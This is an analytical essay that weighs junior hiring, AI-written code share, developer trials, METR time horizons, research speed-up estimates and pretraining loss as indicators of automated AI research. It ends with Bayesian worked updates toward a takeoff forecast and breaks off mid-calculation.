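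Agent hours also don't measure how much useful work the agents do. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Accounts differ on when agents first worked more hours than employees. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives March 2026, whereas *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives May. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the March figure includes agents that run on their own as well as those that employees direct, so May could be when the employee-directed agents alone overtook the employees.

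The number of commits (saved changes to the company's code base) per engineer also rose to 5.1 times its December 2025 level. This doesn't necessarily mean that engineers finished five times as much software, because they can divide the same work into more commits.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated the effect of agents by comparing 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Their method subtracts each engineer's usual output and any change that affected all engineers in the same month. For example, if adopters rose from 20 commits a month to 50 while the others rose from 20 to 30, the estimated effect would be 20 commits, not 30. Output rose by a statistically significant amount after adoption.

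The comparison rules out company-wide growth as an explanation, but engineers chose when to adopt agents. An engineer starting a project that needs a lot of new code has a good reason to begin using agents that month, and would have written more code anyway. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random.

They also found that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code within 90 days at a similar rate to code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and directory. This is reasonable evidence that agents were not producing code that soon had to be thrown away, though some design faults take longer to appear.

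Other companies have seen smaller gains. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and estimated that those who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they would have otherwise. The 24% is an estimated effect of adoption, while Anthropic's 5.1 is a before-and-after ratio, so comparing them directly overstates the difference between the companies.

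Faster coding also doesn't fully translate into employment changes. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents. Both tools made coding more productive, but output and employment did not change to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Experienced engineers do most of the reviewing, so a firm in this position might want more of them even if it didn't want fewer juniors.

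### Shares and numbers

The junior share of hires can fall even if the number of juniors hired stays the same. If a company hires 27 juniors among 100 technical staff, and later 27 among 300, the share falls from 27% to 9%, the same percentages as Anthropic's.

Anthropic's technical hiring grew in absolute terms, according to the extracts in Token Runner, but they do not include the size of the increase. The number of junior hires depends on it:

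| Technical hires later, for every 100 before | Junior hires later, for every 27 before |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9 |
| 200 | 18 |
| 300 | 27 |
| 400 | 36 |

A company that triples in size in a year by growing at a steady percentage rate also roughly triples its yearly hiring, so it is plausible that the number of junior hires fell little or not at all. But growth may have been uneven, and a company that had only doubled its technical hiring would have hired a third fewer juniors.

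The number of juniors on the staff almost certainly rose. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce while the company tripled. For every 100 employees at the start, there were then

100 × 0.61 × 0.21 = 12.8

junior technical staff, and at the end there were

300 × 0.56 × 0.14 = 23.5,

an increase of about 84%. The number would have fallen only if the whole company had grown by less than about 63%. The dates do not match exactly, because the tripling covers one year and the junior shares cover fifteen months. But the company presumably grew over the extra three months as well, which makes a fall even less likely.

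Quiroz-Gutierrez puts Anthropic's workforce at more than 3,500. If 3,500 was the total after the tripling, the company went from about 150 junior technical staff to about 270. These are rough estimates from a press figure, but at this scale, national employment would not have changed noticeably even if Anthropic had stopped hiring juniors altogether.

While AI took over much of Anthropic's coding, labour statistics would have shown the company adding junior programmers. A forecaster who watched only the number of juniors there would have missed the change.

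Juniors' share of hiring is better evidence of AI's effect because it partly removes the effect of growth. If technical hiring tripled and juniors had kept their 27% share, the company would have hired 81 juniors for every 27 it hired before. It hired only 27, so the other 54 jobs went to more experienced people or never existed. But attributing the loss of those 54 junior jobs to AI assumes the share would otherwise have stayed the same.

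### Other reasons for the falling share

Companies often change whom they hire as they grow. A young company that has tripled in size may need people who can lead teams or run large systems, and may have less time to train beginners. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді*, reports that Wilmers and colleagues attribute the smaller technical share of the workforce partly to the natural growth of business functions and partly to coding tools that increasingly let non-technical staff build their own software.

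Non-technical departments such as sales and finance grew even faster than the technical ones, yet their share of juniors hardly changed. If rapid growth by itself had pushed juniors out, it should have done so there too. This is only a partial test, because a growing company's need for experienced engineers may differ from its need for experienced salespeople.

More applications from senior engineers could also reduce the junior share. Anthropic is famous and pays very well, so it may now attract experienced engineers who would not have applied in early 2025. A manager with one vacancy might choose a strong veteran over a promising graduate even if AI did none of the work. This would affect technical departments most, because engineers move easily between technology companies.

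The postings count somewhat against this explanation, since a company decides which grade to advertise before anyone applies. But a company that knows it can get senior engineers may not bother to advertise for juniors. Applicant numbers at each grade would help settle the question. If junior applications per vacancy rose as fast as senior ones and the company still hired a smaller share of juniors, a surge in senior applicants would be a poor explanation.

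Differences between jobs at Anthropic are more direct evidence that AI affects junior hiring. 腾讯科技 reports that the number of juniors grew more slowly in jobs where staff used Claude for more complex work. A company-wide preference for experience would not obviously produce that pattern, though jobs with complex work may already have needed more experience.

Finally, managers may be acting on what they expect AI to do later. According to 爱范儿, Anthropic's staff think AI will be able to do 75% of their work in four years, while American workers in general say 28%. Some of the fall may reflect confidence in future models, and AI labs have more of that confidence than almost any other employer.

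### The critics

Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that Anthropic's study reflected the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares", and that no independent auditors had assessed it. Bot Mutiny reports that the newspaper expected Anthropic to list its shares as early as November 2026. Morgan Frank, whose research on unemployment claims found that AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT, pointed to pandemic overhiring and AI washing as other reasons for job losses. Frank was talking about the wider labour market, though, and overhiring in 2021 is not a good explanation for choices at a company that was tripling in size in 2026.

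Anthropic sells the agents whose effects the study describes, so it gains when customers and investors believe that agents can do an engineer's work. This is a good reason to distrust its choice of measures. The study reports that agents worked six times as many hours as employees, a striking number whose meaning is uncertain. It also reports shares of juniors without the counts that would show whether the company hired fewer of them.

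The fall from 27% to 9% is probably real, and the doubt is mainly about its cause. A company about to go public takes a legal risk if it publishes false figures, and Anthropic's researchers have also published results that make AI look less disruptive. In January 2026, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported an Anthropic study's finding that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the workforce study, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market".

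An outside audit would help only if the auditor could publish the important numbers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, studied the speed of research at Anthropic rather than hiring. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Quarterly counts of junior hires would reveal much less to competitors than that evidence would.

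### What changed after August 2025

An earlier staff survey helps date the change. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier.

Despite this heavy use, more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. They usually worked alongside Claude and checked its output. They also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Since they used Claude for 59% of their work, about 16% of all their work was new, and Claude helped with about 43% that someone would have had to do anyway.

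In August 2025, AI mainly complemented Anthropic's engineers. One senior engineer said the tools were making juniors more productive and bolder about the projects they took on. Another employee said juniors asked questions less often, so they burdened their colleagues less but also learned less from them.

The State of AI reports that nine months later, in May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before the first preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The sharpest fall in junior postings began in December 2025. This timing suggests that hiring responded when engineers could delegate whole tasks to AI, rather than when they began using it in most of their work.

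The evidence for that order is thin. The respondents reported their own productivity, and METR has found that experienced developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. As far as the published comparison shows, no later survey repeated the question about full delegation, so the date when delegation became common is a guess based on other measures. The junior share of hires may also have begun falling before December. If it had already dropped a lot by August 2025, delegation would poorly explain the first part of the fall.

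### Hiring at other labs

Anthropic could change its hiring policy for reasons unrelated to AI progress, so a forecaster would want the same figures for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If the junior share of hires fell only at Anthropic, a quirk of its management would be a likely cause. That explanation would be unlikely if the share fell at all four labs within a few months of each other, shortly after agents improved. The four results would still not be independent, because labs compete for the same people and copy each other's policies.

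Checking the signal requires hiring figures for junior staff at the lab itself. Meta's 2026 job cuts are a poor guide because most of the company's staff do not build AI models. Counts of research scientists joining and leaving Meta do not separate junior from senior researchers. Google's total graduate hiring would be a poor measure of hiring at Google DeepMind, because the lab is part of a much larger company.

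A researcher could use résumé data to make the comparison, by counting the people who join each lab's technical teams each quarter within three years of their first degree and dividing by all technical joiners. Publishing the count as well as the share would avoid the ambiguity in Anthropic's figures. The researcher would also have to treat interns, residents and fellows the same way at each lab, since a lab that moves beginners into temporary programmes would otherwise seem to have stopped hiring them.

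Job postings would be available sooner but harder to compare across labs, because one lab may advertise every junior vacancy separately while another uses a single advertisement to fill fifty. The trend within each lab is therefore more useful than the difference between labs.

### A timeline

The next table compares the dates. The figures for the wider economy come from the payroll, advertising and industry data discussed earlier.

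| Date | Coding tools and their use | Junior technical hiring at Anthropic | Junior employment elsewhere in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | GitHub Copilot not yet generally available | | Advertisements in AI-exposed occupations peak |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | |
| June 2023 | | | Almost half of the fall among young software and customer service workers has happened |
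| 2024 | | | Decline in exposed jobs within the same firm becomes statistically significant |
| February–March 2025 | Anthropic previews Claude Code | Juniors are 27% of hires | |
| July–August 2025 | Most Anthropic engineers can fully delegate at most 20% of their work | | Young workers in exposed jobs are 15% behind those in other jobs |
| Second half of 2025 | Agents begin to spread more widely | Postings begin to fall sharply in December | Relative decline in exposed industries reaches 14%, from 7% before |
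| January 2026 | | Core technical teams discuss needing fewer juniors | |
| March 2026 | Agent hours at Anthropic pass employee hours | | |
| April 2026 | | Engineering and research teams give junior hiring a lower priority | |
| May 2026 | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | | |
| June 2026 | | Juniors are 9% of hires | The 15% gap has grown to 19% |

Junior software employment outside the labs began to decline more than three years before Anthropic's postings dropped, but that early start does not make it a leading indicator of automated engineering in the labs. The proposed inference requires the same cause to be at work in both places, and AI could not yet do much of a junior engineer's job when the decline began.

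The decline within firms that became clear in 2024 is a better candidate. Still, the Anthropic survey suggests that even in August 2025, engineers at a leading lab could fully delegate only a little of their work to AI. If AI reduced junior hiring in 2024, it was probably by making experienced staff faster or changing what employers expected, rather than by doing whole junior jobs.

The acceleration in late 2025 is most consistent with agents as the cause, and it came at almost the same time as the change at Anthropic. Agents did not take years to spread from the labs to other companies. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Microsoft was giving agents to its engineers in early 2026, while Anthropic's teams were rethinking whom to hire.

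Few of these companies would have changed their staffing immediately. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) describes 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which people reported few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic's customers are probably ahead of other employers in using AI. Most of the effect of agents on national employment may therefore still be to come, and the payroll data up to June 2026 may mostly reflect older causes.

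On this evidence, hiring inside the labs is more likely than outside employment to give the earlier signal that agents are replacing junior engineers. Anthropic's job postings dropped within a year of the first preview of Claude Code, and its managers gave AI as a reason. The national data show no clear turning point like this, since the decline was already under way and continued.

But a forecaster can use an early change only once it is visible. Anthropic's junior postings began to fall sharply in December 2025, but the company published the study ten months later, in October 2026. ADP's payroll figures come out after about two months. Even if a lab changes its hiring half a year before other employers, a forecaster who waits for the lab to publish may see the national figures first. Saving a copy of each lab's job listings every month would avoid most of this delay.

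### Why one episode cannot give a lead time

To use junior employment as a warning, a forecaster needs to know how far ahead of the labs it moves. The answer depends on which events one chooses to compare:

| Event elsewhere | Months before Anthropic's postings fell (December 2025) | Months before its teams gave juniors a lower priority (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed advertisements peak (April 2022) | 44 | 48 |
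| Decline within firms becomes clear (taken as January 2024) | 23 | 27 |
| Relative decline in exposed industries grows (taken as July 2025) | 5 | 9 |

The apparent lead ranges from five months to four years depending on which events are compared, so people can pick the row that fits what they already believe about how much warning employment gives. Choosing the events before looking at the data would prevent this, but everyone has already seen the data for this episode.

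Statistical methods don't solve the problem, because two series that both fall steadily match equally well at every delay. Suppose that junior employment elsewhere in month *t* is *x*(*t*) = *a* − *bt*, and that the junior share at a lab is *y*(*t*) = *c* − *dt*. For any delay of *k* months,

*y*(*t*) = (*d*/*b*) × *x*(*t* − *k*) + a constant.

Changing the lag *k* changes only the constant, so the correlation is perfect whether employment leads by two months, leads by two years or follows. Estimating a delay requires turning points, such as the month when each series stops falling and starts to rise. So far each series has had one major decline and no clear recovery.

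Even if everyone agreed on the lead time, a single episode would not show how much lead times vary. The usual estimate of variation divides by the number of episodes minus one, which here is zero, so it can't be calculated. A second episode would help little. If the two lead times were 12 and 24 months, the average would be 18, but a standard 95% prediction interval for the third would be 18 months plus or minus 132. Economists have studied the gap between short-term and long-term interest rates over many recessions, and its lead time before a recession has still varied from about six months to two years.

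The delay is also likely to change as AI improves. Firms took time to learn how to use the first coding agents, but a firm that already has agents can switch to a better model in a day. Hiring could respond much sooner to the next advance, unless labs keep their best models to themselves. Even a perfectly measured lead time from 2025 might therefore be wrong in 2027.

Researchers could make more comparisons by including more labs and occupations. For example, they could measure how long after a lab began handing customer support to AI other companies started hiring fewer support staff. Such cases would overlap in time and share many of the same causes, so twenty of them would provide much less information than twenty independent episodes. They would at least show whether the delay is usually a few months or a few years.

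## Comparing it with direct measures of automated AI research

Junior hiring has no dependable lead time, so its value to a forecaster depends on what it adds to more direct evidence of automated AI research. Much more of that evidence became public in 2026, though most of it comes from the labs or depends on their cooperation.

### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, and Anthropic put its share above 80% in May 2026. These figures describe engineering at the labs themselves, so they are much more closely related to automated AI research than a bank's payroll data is. But they don't measure how much work people have stopped doing.

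Suppose people write as much code as before and AI adds the rest. If AI's share of the total is *a*, the total has grown to 1/(1 − *a*) times its old level, so at 80% the lab produces five times as much code. But an 80% share could also mean that the total is unchanged and people write only a fifth of what they used to.

Anthropic's figures suggest a situation closer to the first case. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If people wrote 20% of that code, each contributor was writing 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times as much as before. Their own output would be unchanged if AI wrote 87.5% of the code. This assumes the eightfold increase and the 20% share count code in the same way.

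Kwa argues that standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, though writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. The argument assumes that code is as good and as concise as before 2025. If an agent uses 300 lines where an engineer would have used 100, the estimate is too high. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

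Measuring effort instead of counting lines of code avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how many hours an engineer would need for each pull request. The models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. These estimates are therefore better for following a trend than for measuring how much work AI has done.

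### Coding activity and finished software

More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was probably not just broken code. But developers who know managers want higher numbers can split one change into two, and some features may work without anyone needing them.

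According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

AI labs could have the same gap. If agents prepare experiments that a lab lacks the chips to run, those experiments add code but not research. Anthropic's counts of commits and agent hours have this weakness too.

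Employers care about finished software, so hiring may follow releases more closely than it follows coding activity. If a firm needs a fixed number of releases and its staff can now produce 30% more, it could manage with about 23% fewer people. If it mistook a 180% rise in coding activity for an equal rise in releases, it would expect to need 64% fewer.

### Trials of developer speed

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI makes developers faster. METR ran one from February to June 2025, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI. That result applies to tools that are now far out of date.

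METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but considers the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and these developers probably gain the most from it.

Developers who refuse to take part can make a trial understate the time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time a task takes for half of developers and does nothing for the rest, so the true average saving is 25%. If four out of five of those who benefit refuse to take part, and everyone else agrees, only one participant in six benefits and the trial finds a saving of about 8%. The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools, but they can't be used to estimate how much time the tools save.

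Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. In May, METR (2026) described a survey that asked technical workers how much more value they produced because of AI. Asking about value is better than asking about speed, since people can use AI to finish unimportant tasks quickly. But people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, criticising the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions.

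There is therefore no reliable recent trial to compare with junior hiring. Even a reliable trial would measure how fast people complete coding tasks, and coding is only part of AI research.

### Time horizons

METR also measures what AI can do without a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the probability of success is

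1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 1 hour 12 minutes. An employer deciding whether to replace a junior would care more about the shorter figure, because someone has to find and fix the failures.

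Claude Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, and current models are much more capable. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One obvious difficulty is that timing people on month-long tasks takes months and costs a lot. Toner and colleagues expect highly automated research to require AI that reliably completes tasks of that length.

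Test tasks are also cleaner than real work. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent agents had written and that had passed automated tests. Real tasks often have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context and involve other people. Junior hiring reflects these difficulties, because an employer that replaces a junior has to cope with all of them.

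METR's time horizons should move earlier than hiring, because a model has to be able to do the work before employers can rely on it. METR can test a model soon after its release, but outsiders usually can't test the models that labs keep for themselves.

### Estimates of research speed-up

The most direct measure of automated AI research is how much AI speeds up a lab's research. METR spent eleven weeks assessing that speedup at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

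According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

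METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, which a count of junior programmers could not have shown. But because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

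Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public benchmark scores for released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Even people with access can disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

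AI's share of the speed-up is the most uncertain number. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a lab has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing lowers AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

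Labour alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double progress. If labour and computing both doubled, progress would double, and computing would account for 45% of the growth. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not cause the acceleration, but the computing used for experiments is a separate input. It is partly a matter of definition whether to credit AI with experiments that the lab funded because AI had made them worthwhile.

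*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) instead estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computing, so doubling its pace through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes computing as well as labour. If the two matter equally, effective labour has to grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

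If Cotra is even roughly right, that is one more reason to watch the junior share of Anthropic's hires instead of its headcount. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR thought AI probably contributed less than other factors to the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic's junior postings began to fall sharply that December, so AI may have changed junior hiring before it became the main cause of faster research. That order would make sense if AI took over coding first, but the dates are too close together and too uncertain to establish which change came first.

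### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, discloses how well successive OpenAI models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants labs to use this measure in shared safety standards.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a body of text the model has not trained on. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the loss, or log-perplexity, is

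−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower loss means better predictions. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reversing the logarithm shows that the typical probability each model assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

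*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, about as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through later stages of training.

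gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no automated research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power for larger training runs. The loss figures alone can't rule this out.

Loss falls when a lab uses more computing, better data or better algorithms, regardless of whether people or agents did the research. A lab with 500 researchers and no agents could therefore have the same loss record as a lab with 50 researchers whose agents design most of the experiments. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing used in training, which would help separate better methods from larger training runs but would not show who invented the methods.

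Identifying who did the work requires records of individual contributions. METR has tried to do this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, by classifying the contributions of people and agents. The speedrun is a much smaller problem than training a frontier model, but outsiders can check METR's findings.

Loss also does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models learn from feedback on their attempts at tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and warned of the same omission. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet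 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) adds that the sharp break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broader capability indices, the ECI and the MCI.

OpenAI's test used a small sample of the company's own code, so training on more code could lower the loss without making a model much better at anything else. A change in how models divide text into tokens may also have affected the comparison with older models.

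### What CSET recommended, and why it expected disputes to continue

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took place in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They listed indicators of automated AI research and marked those that seemed especially valuable or especially easy to collect:

| Mark | Indicators |
|---|---|
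| Valuable and easy to collect | Length of tasks AI can complete; measurements of research progress; researchers' impressions |
| Valuable | Performance on messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly; size and sophistication of tasks that staff delegate |
| Easy to collect | Benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments; gap between internal and public models |
| Neither | Benchmarks for ideas and for strategy; division of research spending; research employment; changes in the tasks that research involves |

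Employment received neither mark, even though the list refers to employment inside the labs. Toner and colleagues still give an example of when it would be useful. If a lab laid off entry-level research engineers and hired research scientists instead, it might expect to automate the engineers' work soon but not the scientists'. Junior hiring at other firms can't show this, because most don't employ AI research scientists.

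Toner and colleagues doubt that better data will settle whether an intelligence explosion, an extremely rapid takeoff, is coming. Participants had different ideas of how research works. Some expected gains to compound, some expected each improvement to bring less further progress, and others expected a few tasks that AI can't do to hold back the rest. A fourth possibility was that people would keep finding new kinds of work that AI could not yet do. In the early stages, all four would look much the same, with AI taking over more tasks and research speeding up.

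Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to count against it. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could attribute this to a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer. Likewise, rapid automation might bring an intelligence explosion closer, or it might only mean that AI was finishing the easy tasks first.

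The reaction to METR's assessment of Anthropic supports part of this view. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took the assessment as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Davidson reasoned that research had roughly doubled in speed without running into a shortage of computing, which ruled out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, so the new data narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Data on junior hiring can narrow it even less, because junior hiring could decline under all four accounts.

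### What hiring adds

The table compares the measures. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Closeness to automated AI research | Delay | Public access | Ease of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring outside the labs | Low: mostly coding, at other firms | About two months to publish, plus the time firms take to react | High | Hard to fake, but many other causes affect it |
| Junior hiring inside the labs | Medium: mostly coding | Ten months in Anthropic's case; almost none for job postings | Low, except for postings | Medium: labs define the grades |
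| AI's share of code | Medium: coding only | Labs decide when to publish | Low: totals only | High: depends on what labs count |
| Trials of developer speed | Low to medium: coding tasks, often outside the labs | Months | High | Low for deliberate distortion, high for bias from refusals |
| Time horizons | Medium: ability, not actual use | Short for released models | High for released models, low for internal ones | Medium: developers can train models on similar tasks |
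| Estimates of research speed-up | High | Weeks to months, when labs allow a study | Low: labs can redact evidence | Medium: labs control access |
| Pretraining loss | Medium: result of research, not who did it | Labs decide when to publish | Low | Medium: depends on the test data |

Junior hiring is a much less direct measure of automated AI research than the share of a lab's code that AI writes, but firms risk their own money when they decide whom to hire. A lab that overstates its share of AI-written code may lose little, while a retailer that wrongly decides it can manage without juniors will miss deadlines or have to recruit more expensive engineers later. Most employers also have no AI models to sell, so they gain less than a lab does from exaggerating what AI can do. Still, their hiring is at best evidence of what they believe AI can do, and they may be cutting jobs for reasons unrelated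 to AI.

People outside the labs can also track junior hiring without the labs' permission. OpenAI could stop publishing its losses, and Anthropic could refuse METR another visit, but neither controls the payroll records of thousands of other firms. Hiring data would therefore become more valuable as an indicator if the labs published less. While they still publish, it is most useful for checking their claims about coding. If labs reported that agents could do nearly all junior engineering, but firms with access to the same agents kept hiring as many juniors per senior as before, forecasters would have good reason to ask whether the agents worked as well outside the labs.

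## Turning the signal into a takeoff forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI does most of the engineering in AI labs, and then learns that firms across the economy are hiring fewer junior programmers. Bayes' rule shows how far the estimate should move. The forecaster converts the probability to odds, dividing the chance that the hypothesis is true by the chance that it is false, and then calculates

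new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

### A worked update

Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probability that AI does most lab engineering is 30%, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Suppose also that an economy-wide fall in junior hiring is 90% likely if AI does most of this work and 60% likely if it doesn't. The 60% is high because interest rates, remote work and other confounders could also cause a fall. Observing a fall multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 0.64 and the probability to 39%.

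A fall in the junior share of hires inside the labs is harder to explain without AI, because the labs have money and are growing. If such a fall is 80% likely when the hypothesis is true and 20% likely when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. This evidence alone would raise the estimate from 30% to 63%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall outside the labs | 1.5 | 39% |
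| Fall inside the labs | 4 | 63% |
| Both, simply multiplied | 6 | 72% |
| Both, with a discount for shared causes | 4.5 | 66% |

The 72% is too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, once we know whether AI does most lab engineering, a fall in one place doesn't make a fall in the other more likely. But the two falls can share causes. For example, executives everywhere may expect AI to do junior work soon, and managers copy each other. If the labs have cut junior hiring even though AI does not do most of their engineering, a shared cause like these is probably responsible, so the chance of a fall outside the labs is higher than 60%. Suppose it is 80%. The ratio for the outside fall is then only 0.90/0.80 = 1.125, and the combined ratio is 4 × 1.125 = 4.5.

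The estimate depends heavily on how likely the fall would have been without automated engineering. Most of the dispute about interest rates, overhiring and remote work is in effect about this probability. If confounders made an economy-wide fall 85% likely anyway, seeing it raises the estimate only from 30% to 31%. If they made it 30% likely, the estimate rises to 56%.

Steady junior hiring would have been more informative than the fall. With the original figures, it is 10% likely if AI does most lab engineering and 40% likely if it doesn't, so it would have lowered the estimate from 30% to 10%.

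A forecaster can easily count the same fall in employment more than once. One who has read about junior programmers' troubles since 2023 has probably already allowed for them in the 30% estimate. Applying a ratio of 1.5 to each of twelve monthly releases would also count one continuing decline twelve times, raising the estimate from 30% to 98%.

How much the signal changes the forecast also depends on the starting estimate. Given what the labs report about AI-written code, a forecaster in late 2026 could reasonably start well above 30%. Starting from 90%, the fall in employment outside the labs raises the estimate only to 93%.

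### From automated engineering to takeoff

Automated engineering is not takeoff, so the forecaster needs another step. Suppose, again for illustration, that takeoff within two years is 40% likely if AI already does most lab engineering and 10% likely if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that AI does most lab engineering, the chance of takeoff is

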